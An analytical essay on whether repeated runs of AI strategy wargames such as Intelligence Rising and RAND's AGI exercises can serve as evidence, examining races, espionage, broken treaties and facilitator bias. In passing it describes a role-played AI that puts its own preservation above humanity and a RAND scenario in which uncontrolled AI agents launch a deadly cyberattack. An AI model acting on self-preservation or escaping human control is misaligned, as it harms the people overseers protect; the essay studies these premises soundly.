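# Treating outcomes across repeated runs of AI strategy games as data

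## What are AI strategy games, and what does one run leave behind?

An AI strategy game is a role-playing exercise about the arrival of very powerful artificial intelligence. Players take the roles of governments and AI companies a few years in the future and act out what might happen. The format comes from military wargames, which began in Prussia in the late eighteenth century and later spread to diplomacy, nuclear crises, business and medicine.

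Most AI strategy games are tabletop exercises, in which people talk their way through decisions as a scenario unfolds. A facilitator leads the session, narrates events and usually decides what the players' actions lead to. Wargamers call this last task adjudication, and it can rest on judgement, on rules or on dice. One complete playing by one group is a run, and all the runs of one game or scenario by one organisation form a series. A few organisers have now led enough runs to report what recurs in them, such as races, broken agreements and alliances between companies and states. Their evidence comes mainly from three formats: Intelligence Rising, an exercise that the AI Futures Project built on its scenario *AI 2027*, and the "Day After AGI" exercises of the research organisation RAND. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do any intellectual task a person can.)

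### Intelligence Rising, turn by turn

The oldest of the three games began in July 2017 as a three-person role-play at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. Shahar Avin of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) was one of the players, and the session "did not end well", according to CSER's *Intelligence Rising*. For the next two years Avin and others ran the game with almost no rules. In *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play*, Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox (2019) reviewed more than 30 events with between 3 and 70 participants, who chose their own roles and could attempt anything. The facilitator's own view of the world largely determined the outcome. Avin and his co-authors acknowledged that patterns were hard to find because the scenarios differed so much, and they expected to find them more easily in a new version with fixed roles and a fixed system for AI research.

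That version grew out of two design workshops, in 2019 and early 2020, and moved online during the pandemic. The main published account, *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025), covers 43 runs between September 2020 and July 2024. The core rules hardly changed over that period.

The four teams are the governments of the United States and China, an American technology company (typically Alphabet or Microsoft) and a Chinese one (typically Tencent or Baidu). Two or three people usually share a team. Each team has scores for soft power (influence), hard power (military force), cyber power and budget, plus a stock of "AI talent" that represents researchers, data and computing power combined.

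A turn represents two years and takes about half an hour. The teams negotiate, and then each commits to two policy actions, which can be anything the players can describe. The designers set the limit at two to make attention scarce. A government that uses one action on its re-election has one left for everything else. Teams may act in secret, but at least one of the two actions must be public under the rules in the players' briefing slides, *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*.

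Each team also divides its talent among research projects on a technology tree, a chart showing which advances lead to others. The online version has two lanes, one for language and models of the world, the other for AI that learns by trial and error in increasingly complex environments. Successful projects add points. For example, at the bottom of the language lane, a general language model adds a point of talent and automated propaganda adds a point of soft power. Applications can also bring "concerns", harmful side effects that the designers wrote in beforehand and that players can try to mitigate. Two systems at the fourth and highest level, an AGI that pursues goals and a broad collection of AI services, count as radically transformative AI (RTAI), meaning AI comparable in effect to the industrial revolution.

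No team knows what the others have ordered until the facilitator resolves everything at once. In examples from Gruetzemacher and colleagues, Alphabet opens research centres in Europe and Africa, the US government grants more visas to AI researchers, and the Chinese government secretly sends hackers into Alphabet's systems. The facilitator has to settle how much talent the visas attract, whether the hackers get in, and who notices, using the teams' power scores and rolls of six-sided dice. A 5 or a 6 is a success, so one die has a one-in-three chance of success, and three dice have about a 70 per cent chance of at least one success. The facilitator largely decides how a successful hack affects the story, and gives secret results to the team concerned and narrates public ones to the room.

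The facilitator also keeps a shared score for global stability, which starts at 7 out of 10. Neglected concerns and hostile acts between the two powers lower it, and everyone loses if it reaches zero. Every second turn, a dice roll decides an American election, weighted by circumstances such as unrest or foreign interference. If the teams have signed a treaty on AI, the facilitator can add a "defection check" by secretly asking each party whether it complies or tries to cheat. The more effort the parties have put into verification, the harder it is to cheat.

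A team wins by holding a three-point lead in one of its scores for a full turn, or by developing RTAI safely. If any team develops RTAI with insufficient safety measures, everybody loses. A final roll usually decides this, and each team that deploys RTAI rolls separately, so the risk depends on how many teams deploy as well as how careful they are. If two teams each had a hypothetical 80 per cent chance of being safe, both would be safe 64 per cent of the time. A count of bad endings therefore reflects both the players' choices to deploy and a large element of chance.

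Most runs have 8 to 12 players and four to six turns. They last about four hours, and Gruetzemacher said in Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* that attempts at a much shorter version had failed. The groups have come from university courses, think tanks, student societies and AI companies, among others. Most players are from Europe or North America, so the portrayal of China's president often reflects how a European or an American imagines him.

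The facilitator shapes much of what happens in a run. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a run in Paris with 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers. An hour in, the American team blocked all chip exports to China. The facilitator announced that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, and the rest of the game proceeded on that basis.

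### The AI Futures and RAND exercises

*AI 2027* is a forecast in which AI systems speed up AI research until superhuman AI arrives at the end of 2027. In the exercise based on it, people play the US government, the leadership and the safety team of a leading AI company, China, the press and public, and the AIs. *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise*, from the Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance, advertised a session that opens in January 2028 with an AI able to work like a remote employee. The facilitator, called "Reality", plays the rest of the world and rolls dice when the result of a contested action is uncertain. Turns last half an hour, as in Intelligence Rising, but cover only one to three months, and a run takes three to four hours.

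Steven Adler, an AI researcher, played the AI in a run with about a dozen people. He rolled dice to determine his character's values and got an AI that would choose its own preservation over what was right for humanity. The AI's abilities then grew at the pace forecast in *AI 2027*. The organisers had set that pace in advance, so repeated runs can't provide evidence about it. In Intelligence Rising, by contrast, a team's progress depends on where it puts its talent and on dice rolls.

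RAND's format is the shortest and most scripted. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-hour exercise with two turns, in which 10 to 16 people play the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the president in a crisis. The facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. In the scenario the paper reports on, Robot Insurgency, players first face a vast cyberattack of unknown origin that has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. In the second turn, set a week later, they learn that AI agents under nobody's control carried it out. All four groups that played the scenario received this news, because RAND had written both turns beforehand.

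Gruetzemacher and colleagues distinguish tabletop exercises from "decision games", in which players respond to a prompt and explain their reasoning. Decision games need no adjudicator because the players' choices don't affect what happens next. RAND calls its format a tabletop exercise, but by this distinction it is close to a decision game. A RAND run therefore gives researchers recommendations, worries and disagreements to count, rather than events such as the treaties, thefts or invasions in a run of Intelligence Rising.

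RAND's totals also need careful reading. In October 2025 RAND's Rich Girven counted 52 runs and more than 1,400 player hours, but the runs covered nine scenarios, so each scenario had fewer than six runs on average. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now reports hundreds of simulations.

### What remains afterwards

An online run of Intelligence Rising takes place in Google Slides and on the chat service Discord, so the slides and typed messages can remain afterwards. People who play in person open the same slides on laptops or phones but bargain aloud. The facilitator has to resolve secret orders and so learns of them, but a threat that one team mutters to another may reach nobody else. Online runs are likely to leave more text, but Gruetzemacher and colleagues found the whole story easier for facilitators to follow in person than online, where it ran through many parallel video calls and private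 messages.

The organisers encouraged facilitators to fill in a form after every run, and facilitators did so for 17 of the 43 runs. The form covered the date, the place, the kind of group, any changes to the format, and a narrative of the early, middle, late and closing stages. Facilitators also used it to rank how far eleven themes had been present, including espionage, military threats, and agreements between states or companies. For about a quarter of the runs, they also wrote a report for the client. At least about fifteen runs therefore have neither document, and the published account of those runs depends on what three people remembered, possibly years later.

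A run can also leave a record of players' objections. Avin and colleagues report that each session of the early games ended with a debrief, in which the facilitator revealed whatever had stayed hidden and asked players to record any disagreement with how actions had turned out. If these objections were kept systematically, they would be a useful check on the facilitator's version of events.

RAND assigns a dedicated notetaker to each run, and analysts who watched it review the notes afterwards. These notes are more reliable than memory, but they are selective. Notetakers listen for the issues that were central to the discussion and for the capabilities and plans that players wanted, including any they only implied they wanted. Outsiders have less information about the AI Futures exercise. One reader of *Help the AI 2027 team make an online AGI wargame*, the project's appeal for a software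 developer, found very little about the exercise's mechanics in the *AI 2027* summary and asked whether a write-up existed.

### Games that teach and games that find things out

A teaching game succeeds if the players learn something, even if nobody records what happened. A research game needs a question that its designers set beforehand, reasonably steady conditions from run to run, and a record that other people can check.

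Gruetzemacher and colleagues write that Intelligence Rising was "primarily designed for pedagogical purposes", but argue that its open range of actions also makes it useful for exploring possible futures. CSER's three stated aims for the game are to make RTAI and its risks feel plausible to policy teams and students, to pass on lessons from AI governance research, and to study how these audiences think about the subject. Evaluations of the game include surveys before and after play. The charity that now runs it had an income of £306,497 in the year to April 2025, and its entry in the Charity Commission's register mentions giving key decision-makers insight into the consequences of their choices.

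This teaching purpose affects the data. The designers made AI progress in the game faster than their own median estimates so that players would leave thinking that progress might exceed expectations. (They later found the pace surprisingly accurate.) Facilitators who are there to teach also intervene. In Paris, when no team had put resources into safety research that turn, the moderator, Gruetzemacher, told the players that an AI catastrophe was now a matter of time, and that their world might stand a chance if they worked together. They kept racing, and one team eventually deployed a system it was not sure was safe. Gruetzemacher told TIME that he hoped players would leave with "a more visceral sense of how fast things can go catastrophically wrong". Intervening like this makes sense in teaching, but it would worry an experimenter because it tells the subjects which answer is right.

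The AI Futures Project also recommends its exercise as a way for players to form their own view of how AI will go, and it hopes millions of people will eventually play an online version. RAND comes closest to research, since it asks in every scenario about the issues players struggled to judge, the capabilities they lacked, and the plans they wished someone had written. Girven describes the goal as "not prediction but preparedness", but also says that each run "adds data". Smith and colleagues leave the search for trends across many runs of one scenario to later work. So nobody built any of these games to measure how often something happens.

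### Three questions about one result

Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that no team in the runs they observed chose to delay deploying RTAI because of imminent safety concerns, even though the facilitator explicitly offered that option in almost every run.

Any account of what happened in these 43 runs depends on how many reached the point of deployment, what counted as a delay, and how well three facilitators remember the runs for which they didn't fill in a form.

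Even with a complete and accurate record of 43 runs, we would not know what a 44th group would do, especially with another facilitator or players from a different background. Researchers also have to decide which runs count as the same game. Gruetzemacher and colleagues left out runs that used a "policy tree", a mechanic added in 2023. Smith and colleagues made small changes to Robot Insurgency between its four runs, but the players varied much more than the script. Nine of the twelve players in the third run were junior analysts, while all eleven in the fourth were current or former government officials.

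More runs do not by themselves show what would happen in the real world. The players who deployed had half an hour, a score to win and a die to roll, and they risked nothing outside the game. The directors of a real company would have lawyers, regulators, far more time and their own lives at stake. Even if a thousand runs all ended in deployment, we could infer what those directors would do only if we had a separate reason to think they would decide for the same reasons as the players.

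## What recurred across 43 games of Intelligence Rising?

Three facilitators led the 43 runs of Intelligence Rising that Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe. The study mostly records what those three remember from almost 200 hours of play, and nobody went back to count events such as treaties or invasions. A fourth author, Alexander Saeri, who was not a facilitator, led a structured elicitation, a procedure for drawing out experts' beliefs and combining their answers.

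### How three memories became twelve clusters

Saeri and the facilitators first agreed to ask what policymakers most need to hear about AI over the next ten years, which storylines and behaviours had recurred in play, and how running the game had changed the facilitators' own views. Saeri then gave each facilitator a refresher document made from their own post-run forms. Forms exist for only 17 of the 43 runs, so these documents left out most of the series. The facilitators could also reread the reports they had written for clients. Each facilitator listed answers alone, and then Saeri showed all the answers as virtual sticky notes in a joint session. The facilitators sorted the notes into named clusters and added observations as they talked.

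Writing the lists separately was sensible because it kept the most confident person from setting the agenda. But the facilitators had been swapping lessons for four years, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that their reflections are not independent. They also don't report which items appeared on all three lists and which on only one, which would have come closest to a check on agreement. Nobody checked the finished clusters against the records for runs that didn't fit.

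Such a check would have been hard anyway. According to the list of runs at the end of the paper, 33 of the 43 games had a single facilitator. So for about three quarters of the games, only one of the three people sorting the notes had seen what happened, and the other two could not confirm or correct that person's account.

The forms may also have influenced the answers. Facilitators used them to rank themes that included agreements, military threats, espionage and competition for research talent, and all four appear in the clusters. The published study does not include the rankings, although they are the closest thing the series has to coded data.

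The question about recurring storylines produced twelve clusters. The right-hand column below gives the facilitators' own words for how often something happened.

| Cluster | What the facilitators report | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage and cyberwarfare | Teams spy, steal research and deceive one another | Deception "in most games" |
| Several winners | More than one team develops RTAI on the final turn | "often" |
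| Technology races | Companies race when all research is public | "almost always" |
| Destabilising races | The runner-up attacks the leader | "in quite a few games" |
| Blocs | Companies side with their home governments | No frequency given |
| Taiwan | It comes up but does not decide the result | "often" |
| Hard cooperation | Agreements on RTAI are rare, and parties defect | "few games"; defections "common" |
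| Reactive policy | Governments act late, and stability falls | "usually"; "nearly always" |
| American elections | A swing to the right disrupts earlier strategy | "usually" |
| Autonomous weapons | American companies build them in return for resources | "in quite a few games" |
| Hoarding | Players concentrate on acquiring AI talent | No frequency given |
| Supply chains | Disruption slows AI without stopping it | "tend to" |

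The paper gives exact figures for the date, client, place and payment of the runs, but almost none for what happened in them. The only two figures for events are that China invaded Taiwan in "around a third of the most recent games" and that zero teams delayed RTAI over imminent safety concerns. The other statements about events are impressions, and a reader can't tell how many runs "quite a few" means.

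### Racing, and attacks on the leader

When all research was public, companies almost always ended up racing one another. They poached each other's staff, favoured projects that increased their research capacity, and tried to be first to each advance. In most runs, governments joined the race through companies, by funding them, buying their services or forming partnerships with them. States competed directly in "a large minority" of runs, which often required nationalisation because the companies were so far ahead of the governments in research.

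These categories overlap. Gruetzemacher and colleagues use "nationalisation" here to include public–private partnerships, but they also list such partnerships among the ways states race by proxy. A run in which Washington partners with Microsoft could therefore count as either a proxy race or direct competition, and "most" and "a large minority" may include some of the same runs.

The finding about companies was also repeated without its condition, "when all research is made public". That condition matters because teams in this game can keep their research secret. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) quotes a sentence from the study's 2024 preprint in which a race dynamic "generally emerges between tech firms", with no such condition, and says the project "validates growing alarm" about runaway competition. That claim is too strong, because Gruetzemacher and his co-authors describe the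 game as dealing with conditions that resemble a race to advanced AI. Runs that begin in those conditions can show what sort of race people fall into, but they are weak evidence that people would race in the first place.

The company players' actions on safety are more informative, since no rule required them. Players spent a good deal of time persuading governments, including the rival one, that safety mattered, but put most of their talent into making AI more capable. As RTAI came within reach, they hurried through the safety research they had skipped or tried to get governments to pay for it. When Avin and colleagues introduced the structured version of the game, one of the seven questions they hoped it would explore was how far states would "pick up the tab" for harms caused by their corporate champions. The 43-run study reports that companies asked for help with the cost of safety, but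 not how often a government paid.

In quite a few runs, the race ended with the second-placed side, usually a government and its allied company, attacking the leader to stop it from reaching RTAI. In a typical case, China and Tencent learned from public research or spying that Alphabet was close, and launched a joint cyber operation to halt or steal its work. According to the facilitators, the runner-up sees a rival's RTAI as a threat to its existence unless a treaty already guarantees other states' autonomy. China was more likely to attack when the race had narrowed to two American companies that were neglecting safety.

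A few runs went as far as nuclear weapons. In the facilitators' experience, military conflict "never improves endgame scenarios", because it destroys data centres, talent and safety research and gives everybody a reason to hurry. I would not fully trust the word "never", because this result comes partly from the rules. Teams spend talent on safety research, so a strike that destroys talent lowers the chance of a safe ending whatever the players do next.

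Gruetzemacher and his co-authors give a rough frequency for only one theme, Taiwan. In around a third of the most recent runs, competition for chips led China to invade the island and seize the factories of TSMC, the company that makes most of the world's advanced chips. They don't define "most recent", so a third could mean four invasions in the last twelve runs or ten in the last thirty. They write in their list of clusters that fighting over Taiwan is generally not a "game changer", but in their discussion they write that an invasion sets American and other Western companies back significantly. Both can be true if the setback seldom changes who wins, which could be checked by counting the winners in runs with and without an invasion.

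### Companies and their governments

Alliances between AI companies and states formed in a fairly regular order. The two Chinese teams behaved almost as one from the start. Their players spent most turns planning together at the same table without being told to, although the facilitator had presented them as separate teams. The American government spent its early turns courting the American companies. By mid-run, the teams tended to set up joint bodies, such as an industry collaboration on safety or a public–private partnership to develop new capabilities. Late in the run, China often nationalised its company outright, while the American companies joined a partnership or, in one of the paper's examples, sold the government a majority stake in Microsoft's AI division.

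The American alliances were looser and less honest. Companies often wanted something in return, such as favourable regulation. They often kept the final decision on whether to deploy RTAI, while the government's role was to protect them, by force if necessary. The US government very rarely used the Defense Production Act, which Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe as effectively allowing federal agencies to take control of companies critical to national security. They suggest the companies had by then become too rich and influential for that. American companies also acted behind their government's back much more often than Chinese ones. In quite a few runs they agreed to build autonomous weapons in exchange for government resources, and many times they did the research in secret.

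Some of the contrast between the two countries comes from the adjudication. When an American team tries to nationalise a company, the facilitator requires extra checks, including a roll to represent opposition in Congress and a soft-power contest to represent the company's legal challenge. The facilitators regard full nationalisation as acceptable in China but not in the West, and they varied in how they resolved attempts at it. So the lower rate of nationalisation in America partly reflects a belief the designers brought to the game. It may well be correct, but it didn't come from the players. The Chinese teams' habit of sharing a table is better evidence about the players, though perhaps not about China.

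The facilitators think the alliances helped. In their view, nationalisation, especially when combined with international agreements, solved the coordination problem most effectively and gave the best chance of winning. They saw China as generally more successful at developing safe RTAI within its own borders, largely because it could easily nationalise its companies. They add that only a small number of runs reached this position, and that deception could still undo it late in the game. Groups that manage both nationalisation and a treaty may also be unusually good at cooperating, in which case they might have done well under another arrangement.

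### Theft, late policy and broken agreements

Theft of AI secrets was "one of the most common things seen in all games", which could mean that it happened in every game or that it was among the most common events across the series. Teams used their cyber power early to spy and to sabotage research. Later, cyber power often decided the result, because one bloc would lead in cyber power while the other led in AI. The facilitators found this split surprisingly common. The bloc behind in AI could then steal its rival's work, sometimes even after the rival's companies and government had pooled their defences. A theft on the final turn could leave a second bloc able to deploy RTAI minutes before the game ended.

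The facilitators also noticed that building up military force could be less destabilising than building up cyber power. They suggest this is because armies grow in public while hacking capacity grows in secret, and because players saw hacking as a smaller breach of international norms. I would trust the observation more than the explanation. Facilitators resolve the secret orders, so they were well placed to see what followed a build-up, but they were guessing at what players thought of it unless somebody asked them.

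Governments were slow in most runs. Companies created problems faster than governments could deal with them, and some government players were still working on misinformation or data rules while companies were automating jobs on a large scale or pursuing RTAI. In the paper's example, global stability falls from 7 to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say they built the game so that companies would race ahead and cause trouble unless governments acted in advance. The failure to act in advance came from the players, and the facilitators attributed it partly to a lack of inventive ideas.

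The US team was preoccupied with elections much of the time and sometimes spent its actions purely on winning the next one. When the presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican, the new government often dropped the previous strategy, and other states could no longer rely on American promises. In March 2025 Gruetzemacher told Axios that the race depended heavily on who governed in Washington, and that real events were confirming this. But the facilitators report that players portrayed Republican presidents in very different ways, and that even American players were poor at switching between presidents of different parties. Some of the disruption may therefore have come from players having to change roles mid-game.

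The study's abstract describes international agreements as a recurring theme, but in the list of clusters, agreements to slow down or jointly develop RTAI occurred in only a "few" runs. The abstract may refer to other kinds of agreement, such as those on sharing safety research. Races between states often led to negotiations near the end, but these usually failed for lack of time.

When teams reached an agreement on RTAI, at least one team with substantial research capacity usually defected. This can happen even if most teams comply. If four parties sign a treaty and each has an independent 30 per cent chance of cheating, the chance that all four comply is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 24 per cent, so at least one party cheats in about 76 per cent of treaties. The study reports only the combined result, and the facilitators would need to record each party's choice to tell whether defection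 was widespread or limited to one team.

The game also makes cheating easier than it is for a real government. It tests compliance with a defection check, in which the facilitator raises the idea of cheating and the player only has to say yes. A real government has to think of cheating, find people willing to do it and keep them quiet.

### No team waited

The claim that no team delayed deploying RTAI because of imminent safety concerns is easier to trust than most of the others. A single exception would refute it, and a team about to win but stopping out of fear of its own system would have been memorable. People are better at remembering whether they ever saw something than whether it happened in a third of cases or half. The facilitator's prompt also strengthens the result. Asking players whether they want to cheat probably leads some to cheat. Asking whether they want to wait should likewise,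 if anything, lead some to wait, but none did.

The sample size is less clear because Gruetzemacher and colleagues don't state how many runs reached the point of deployment. They write that the facilitator put the choice to the deploying team "in almost all games", which suggests that nearly every run had such a team. Since several teams often developed RTAI on the final turn, the number of teams that declined to wait could exceed the number of runs. However, at least about fifteen runs have neither a form nor a client report, and the only evidence for most runs is one facilitator's word.

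The wording is also narrow. A team that held back because of a treaty, an attack on it or failed research would not count as an exception. Neither would a team that stopped earlier, as some evidently did. Later in the paper, the facilitators write that a decision to pause AI development before reaching RTAI "frequently results in better outcomes". The pause gave players time to verify that their systems were safe and "often prevented catastrophic scenarios".

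The two statements are compatible if players sometimes paused while RTAI was still some way off, but never after it was ready to deploy. That would be more useful than either statement alone, because it would suggest that an agreement to stop has to come early. It would also fit the facilitators' observation that in almost every run at least one team championed AI safety, sometimes starting only midway through.

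The game's fixed end could also explain this. An early pause delays a team by only a turn or two. RTAI often arrives on the final turn, when a team that waits has no later turn in which to deploy and so gives up its chance of winning that way. A company that waits six months in the real world may lose its lead, but it can still deploy afterwards. To separate the two explanations, an organiser could let some groups play two more turns and see whether any of them waits.

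The evidence that pausing helps is weak. The paper uses "frequently" to describe what followed a pause, but it doesn't report how many runs had one. There were few agreements to slow down, so joint pauses were probably rare too. Claiming that a pause prevented a catastrophe also requires knowing what would have happened without it, which nobody observed. Under the game's rules, players who pause can put more talent into safety research, which improves their odds. The facilitators call such caution "perhaps less realistic".

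Suppose Alphabet has completed everything it needs for AGI, then spends a turn on safety research before building it. One reader could count this run as a pause that led to a better outcome, while another could count it as a delay over imminent safety concerns, which would make the count of zero for such delays wrong. The paper has no definition that would decide between the two readings.

### From the runs to advice for governments

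Gruetzemacher and colleagues also set out five insights for policymakers that the facilitators agreed on. Much of the support for these insights comes from outside the game. The argument that power over AI is concentrated in a few hands rests on DeepMind's early hold on research talent, the market for Nvidia's chips and the partnerships between start-ups and large technology companies. The games could hardly have shown anything but concentration, since the designers usually gave all the leading research to two companies. The argument that regulators lag behind technology draws on the examples of cars and social media as well as on the games. Both arguments may be right, but the games add little evidence for either.

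Under the recommendations, governments should consider imposing strict regulation even before scientific consensus or compelling evidence of harm, and extending it to chip makers and to government AI research. Senior advisers should treat the technologies behind AI progress as comparable in importance to national security. Governments should also explore nationalisation early and perhaps prepare the legal means now, so that leaders could use them at very short notice.

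The recommendation on nationalisation has the most direct link to the runs, but the link is weak because it rests on a small number of runs in which nationalisation and agreements occurred together, with no comparison against similar runs that lacked them. Direct races between states also often involved nationalisation, and in quite a few runs the runner-up attacked the leader. A government that takes over its leading AI company might coordinate better at home but alarm its rival abroad, and the study has no figures that show which effect is larger. The authors recommend only that governments assess and prepare the option, which is easier to defend than recommending that they use it.

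The facilitators' advice on cooperation is better supported. Good endings "almost always" required coordination between teams that had strong reasons to compete. The facilitators saw this coordination take many forms, including shared safety research, joint regulation, and treaties with verification. But even a treaty that every team kept typically led to a dice roll for safety at the end.

The facilitators also describe how the series changed their minds. They became significantly more worried about a direct military conflict over AI. As researchers living in Britain and the United States, they also became more accepting of a Chinese "win", provided that an agreement protected the autonomy of Western states. They now regard such guarantees as often necessary for the best outcomes. Some of their remaining optimism comes from "a handful of games" in which players coordinated. These reports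 are evidence of how four years of facilitating affects facilitators, who also brought their changing views to the later games, where they decided the results of players' actions.

### The unpublished evaluation and the missing runs

A planned paper on how the game changed its players does not seem to have been published. Gruetzemacher and colleagues offer some impressions of the game's effect on participants, for example that large changes of belief are possible, and refer to separate research based on surveys and interviews. CSER promised publications based on its evaluations "shortly". The *Annual Report and Unaudited Financial Statements* (2024) of Technology Strategy Roleplay, the charity that runs the game, listed two papers in preparation, one on changes in players' attitudes, knowledge and behaviour, and one on the facilitators' reflections, which came out in 2025.

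The facilitators can report only that players deployed RTAI. A survey could help with the central finding by asking those players how safe they believed it was and why they went ahead. Their answers would show whether they misjudged the risk, accepted it or just wanted to finish the game.

Even the number of players is uncertain. The charity's figure of about 150 participants since November 2022 comes from multiplying 19 recorded runs by an assumed average of eight people. *Science 2030*, by Brammer, Vora and colleagues, describes a newer game about AI and science that Google DeepMind staff designed with Avin, and gives a total of more than 250 players for Intelligence Rising. The smallest group sizes in the 43-run study add up to 252, and the usual size of 8 to 12 would give several hundred, unless many people played more than once.

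The study also leaves out some runs, listing 14 for a period in which Technology Strategy Roleplay recorded 19. The others may have used the "policy tree", which draws on AI governance research, or may have had a different facilitator, since the charity had at least eight by April 2024, four of them still in training. No account of the policy-tree runs seems to have been published. They would make a useful comparison, because the facilitators attribute late and unimaginative policy partly to players' lack of ideas. If players who had the policy tree still acted too late, the pace that the designers built into the game would be a better explanation than a lack of ideas.

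## What do other repeated AI exercises report?

RAND has led more runs than the organisers of Intelligence Rising, but its runs add up to no more player hours. Girven had counted 52 RAND runs by October 2025, with a total of more than 1,400 player hours, which works out at 13 or 14 people per two-hour run. Forty-three runs of Intelligence Rising, at four hours each and with the usual 8 to 12 players, would come to between 1,400 and 2,100 player hours.

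RAND writes up its runs by scenario in "after-action reports". These collect the players' answers to its standing questions about hard judgements, missing capabilities and missing plans, or "playbooks". Readers can't count winners or disasters from these reports because each exercise stops after the second discussion, when the players have settled on their advice but before anyone learns whether it would have worked.

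### Two Moonshots

The RAND scenario closest to Intelligence Rising is Two Moonshots, which six groups played. In the first turn, American intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within twelve months. In the second, a leading American AI company says it has crossed a threshold that amounts to AGI and asks the US government for direct support. As in Intelligence Rising, the race is already under way when play begins, but the runs do show how people argue about joining it.

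In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*, Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) trace the players' advice to a few beliefs. Players who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain an advantage wanted an aggressive response, even if it meant bypassing normal government procedures. Those who feared falling behind China more than they feared AI wanted to slow China down or speed America up. Those who put safety first were willing to give up some of America's lead in exchange for an understanding with China. The definition of AGI also mattered, because it determined how much time players thought they had.

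This complements the results from Intelligence Rising, where the facilitators describe what teams did in a race but can often only guess why. But RAND's key findings don't give the size of either camp, and a discussion can't show whether the belief or the preference came first. A player who already wants to beat China has a good reason to argue that AGI brings a lasting advantage. RAND could test this by asking players to write down their beliefs before the discussion.

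The players also often favoured helping AI companies through capital investment and looser energy rules, and they saw opportunities to give companies access to sensitive or even classified data. American companies in Intelligence Rising bargained for this kind of help, then sometimes acted without telling the government. In Two Moonshots the company exists only in the briefing, so it can ask for help but can't deceive anyone.

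### Four runs of Robot Insurgency

Smith and colleagues published the players' backgrounds for each run of Robot Insurgency, the scenario about rogue AI agents. "Principals" are the most senior officials, and the analysts came from RAND and other research organisations.

| Players | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former government principals | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
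| Current or former government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 10 |
| Senior analysts | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 18 |
| Junior analysts | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 | 15 |
| All players | 14 | 13 | 12 | 11 | 50 |

Analysts outnumbered officials by about two to one, and 11 of the 17 officials were in the fourth run. So the series consists of three discussions mainly among analysts and one among officials. Smith and colleagues write that two groups had principals in roles they knew first-hand and that the other two mixed former principals with analysts, but their table lists no principals in the third run.

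RAND made small changes to the story and the available courses of action between runs, to sharpen the discussion based on earlier runs. Smith and colleagues don't list these changes. If the runs are numbered in the order they were played, the officials in the fourth run received the most revised version, and any difference between their discussion and the others could come from the revised script as well as from their experience.

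In every run, the group asked who had carried out the cyberattack, whether more attacks would follow, and whether the government could shut down vulnerable robots, vehicles and control systems on a large scale. After learning that AI agents were responsible, all four groups looked for ways to strike back, from isolating a data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. They also wanted backups of essential systems and considered cooperation with China vital. Only two groups discussed how the public would react. Neither could agree on what civilians should do, and some players suggested that people might destroy dangerous machines themselves.

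The attacker's identity mattered so much because different attackers called for incompatible responses. Players regarded an attack by China as an act of war and wanted to pre-empt Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. But if terrorists or a rogue AI were responsible, the United States would need China's help. Players therefore wanted a quick way to trace AI-enabled attacks and looked for "no-regret" measures, such as protecting military communications, that would make sense whoever was responsible.

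All four groups raised the attacker's identity, but this is weak evidence about what officials would think of unprompted, because RAND had withheld the identity and then asked players how to respond without it. The groups' interest in shutdowns was also unsurprising, since the scenario had the government considering a shutdown of digital systems.

All four groups proposed large-scale coordination with companies, allies and civil society once the AI agents had spread, but players in only one pointed out that the AI would probably have compromised the telecommunications they needed for this. The other three groups apparently missed this serious flaw in their plans. Real officials might miss it too, so a government preparing for such a crisis could learn more from points like this, which only some groups raised, than from those on which everyone agreed.

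A count of two also has to be compared with the number of groups that had the chance to raise the issue. Two of the four groups worried that requiring manufacturers to build shutdown switches into networked products could harm security and civil rights. Both raised this while "backcasting", an exercise in which players work out what could have prevented the crisis. RAND asks only some groups to do this. If the other two groups did no backcasting, "two out of two" would be a better description than "two out of four".

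Adding up the items in the report's lists wouldn't make sense either. The wish to shut down vulnerable systems appears under two key issues, one capability, and one playbook, so someone counting entries would record what is largely one idea four times.

Smith and colleagues want a "sufficiently large number" of runs before they look for trends in a scenario, but they don't say how many that is. They plan to vary the scenario. Future groups might, for instance, be able to trace the attack quickly or start with better-protected infrastructure. More runs of the original version would only add to the list of capabilities that players ask for, but comparing the new groups with the first four could show whether having those capabilities would change players' decisions.

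### Pandemics, lost jobs and European cabinets

Viral Uplift has had ten runs, with 119 players in total. In the scenario, an AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, while several states and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) report in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* that players' advice depended on whether they thought AI merely amplified biological threats or changed them fundamentally. It also depended on whether they preferred to restrict AI models or focus on the people who might misuse them.

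The players' highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning, which could be expected after two hours in a simulated pandemic. The result would be more useful with the number of groups that put it first, because players in the same room influence one another. One persuasive epidemiologist could win over eleven colleagues in one group without affecting the other nine groups.

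RAND's newest and largest report, *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (Shenk, Girven and colleagues, 2026), draws on 26 games from April 2025 to May 2026, with players from government, business and civil society. The two scenarios are called "Economic Crisis" and "Business and Civil Society". In "nearly every game", players warned that AGI could rapidly displace entire categories of workers and overwhelm existing safety nets.

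This is closer to a run frequency than most of what RAND has published, but "nearly every" could mean 25 of 26 games, or perhaps 21. People are also likely to talk about jobs when the scenario is an economic crisis. It would be more surprising if groups dealing with a virus or a cyberattack had brought up unemployment as often.

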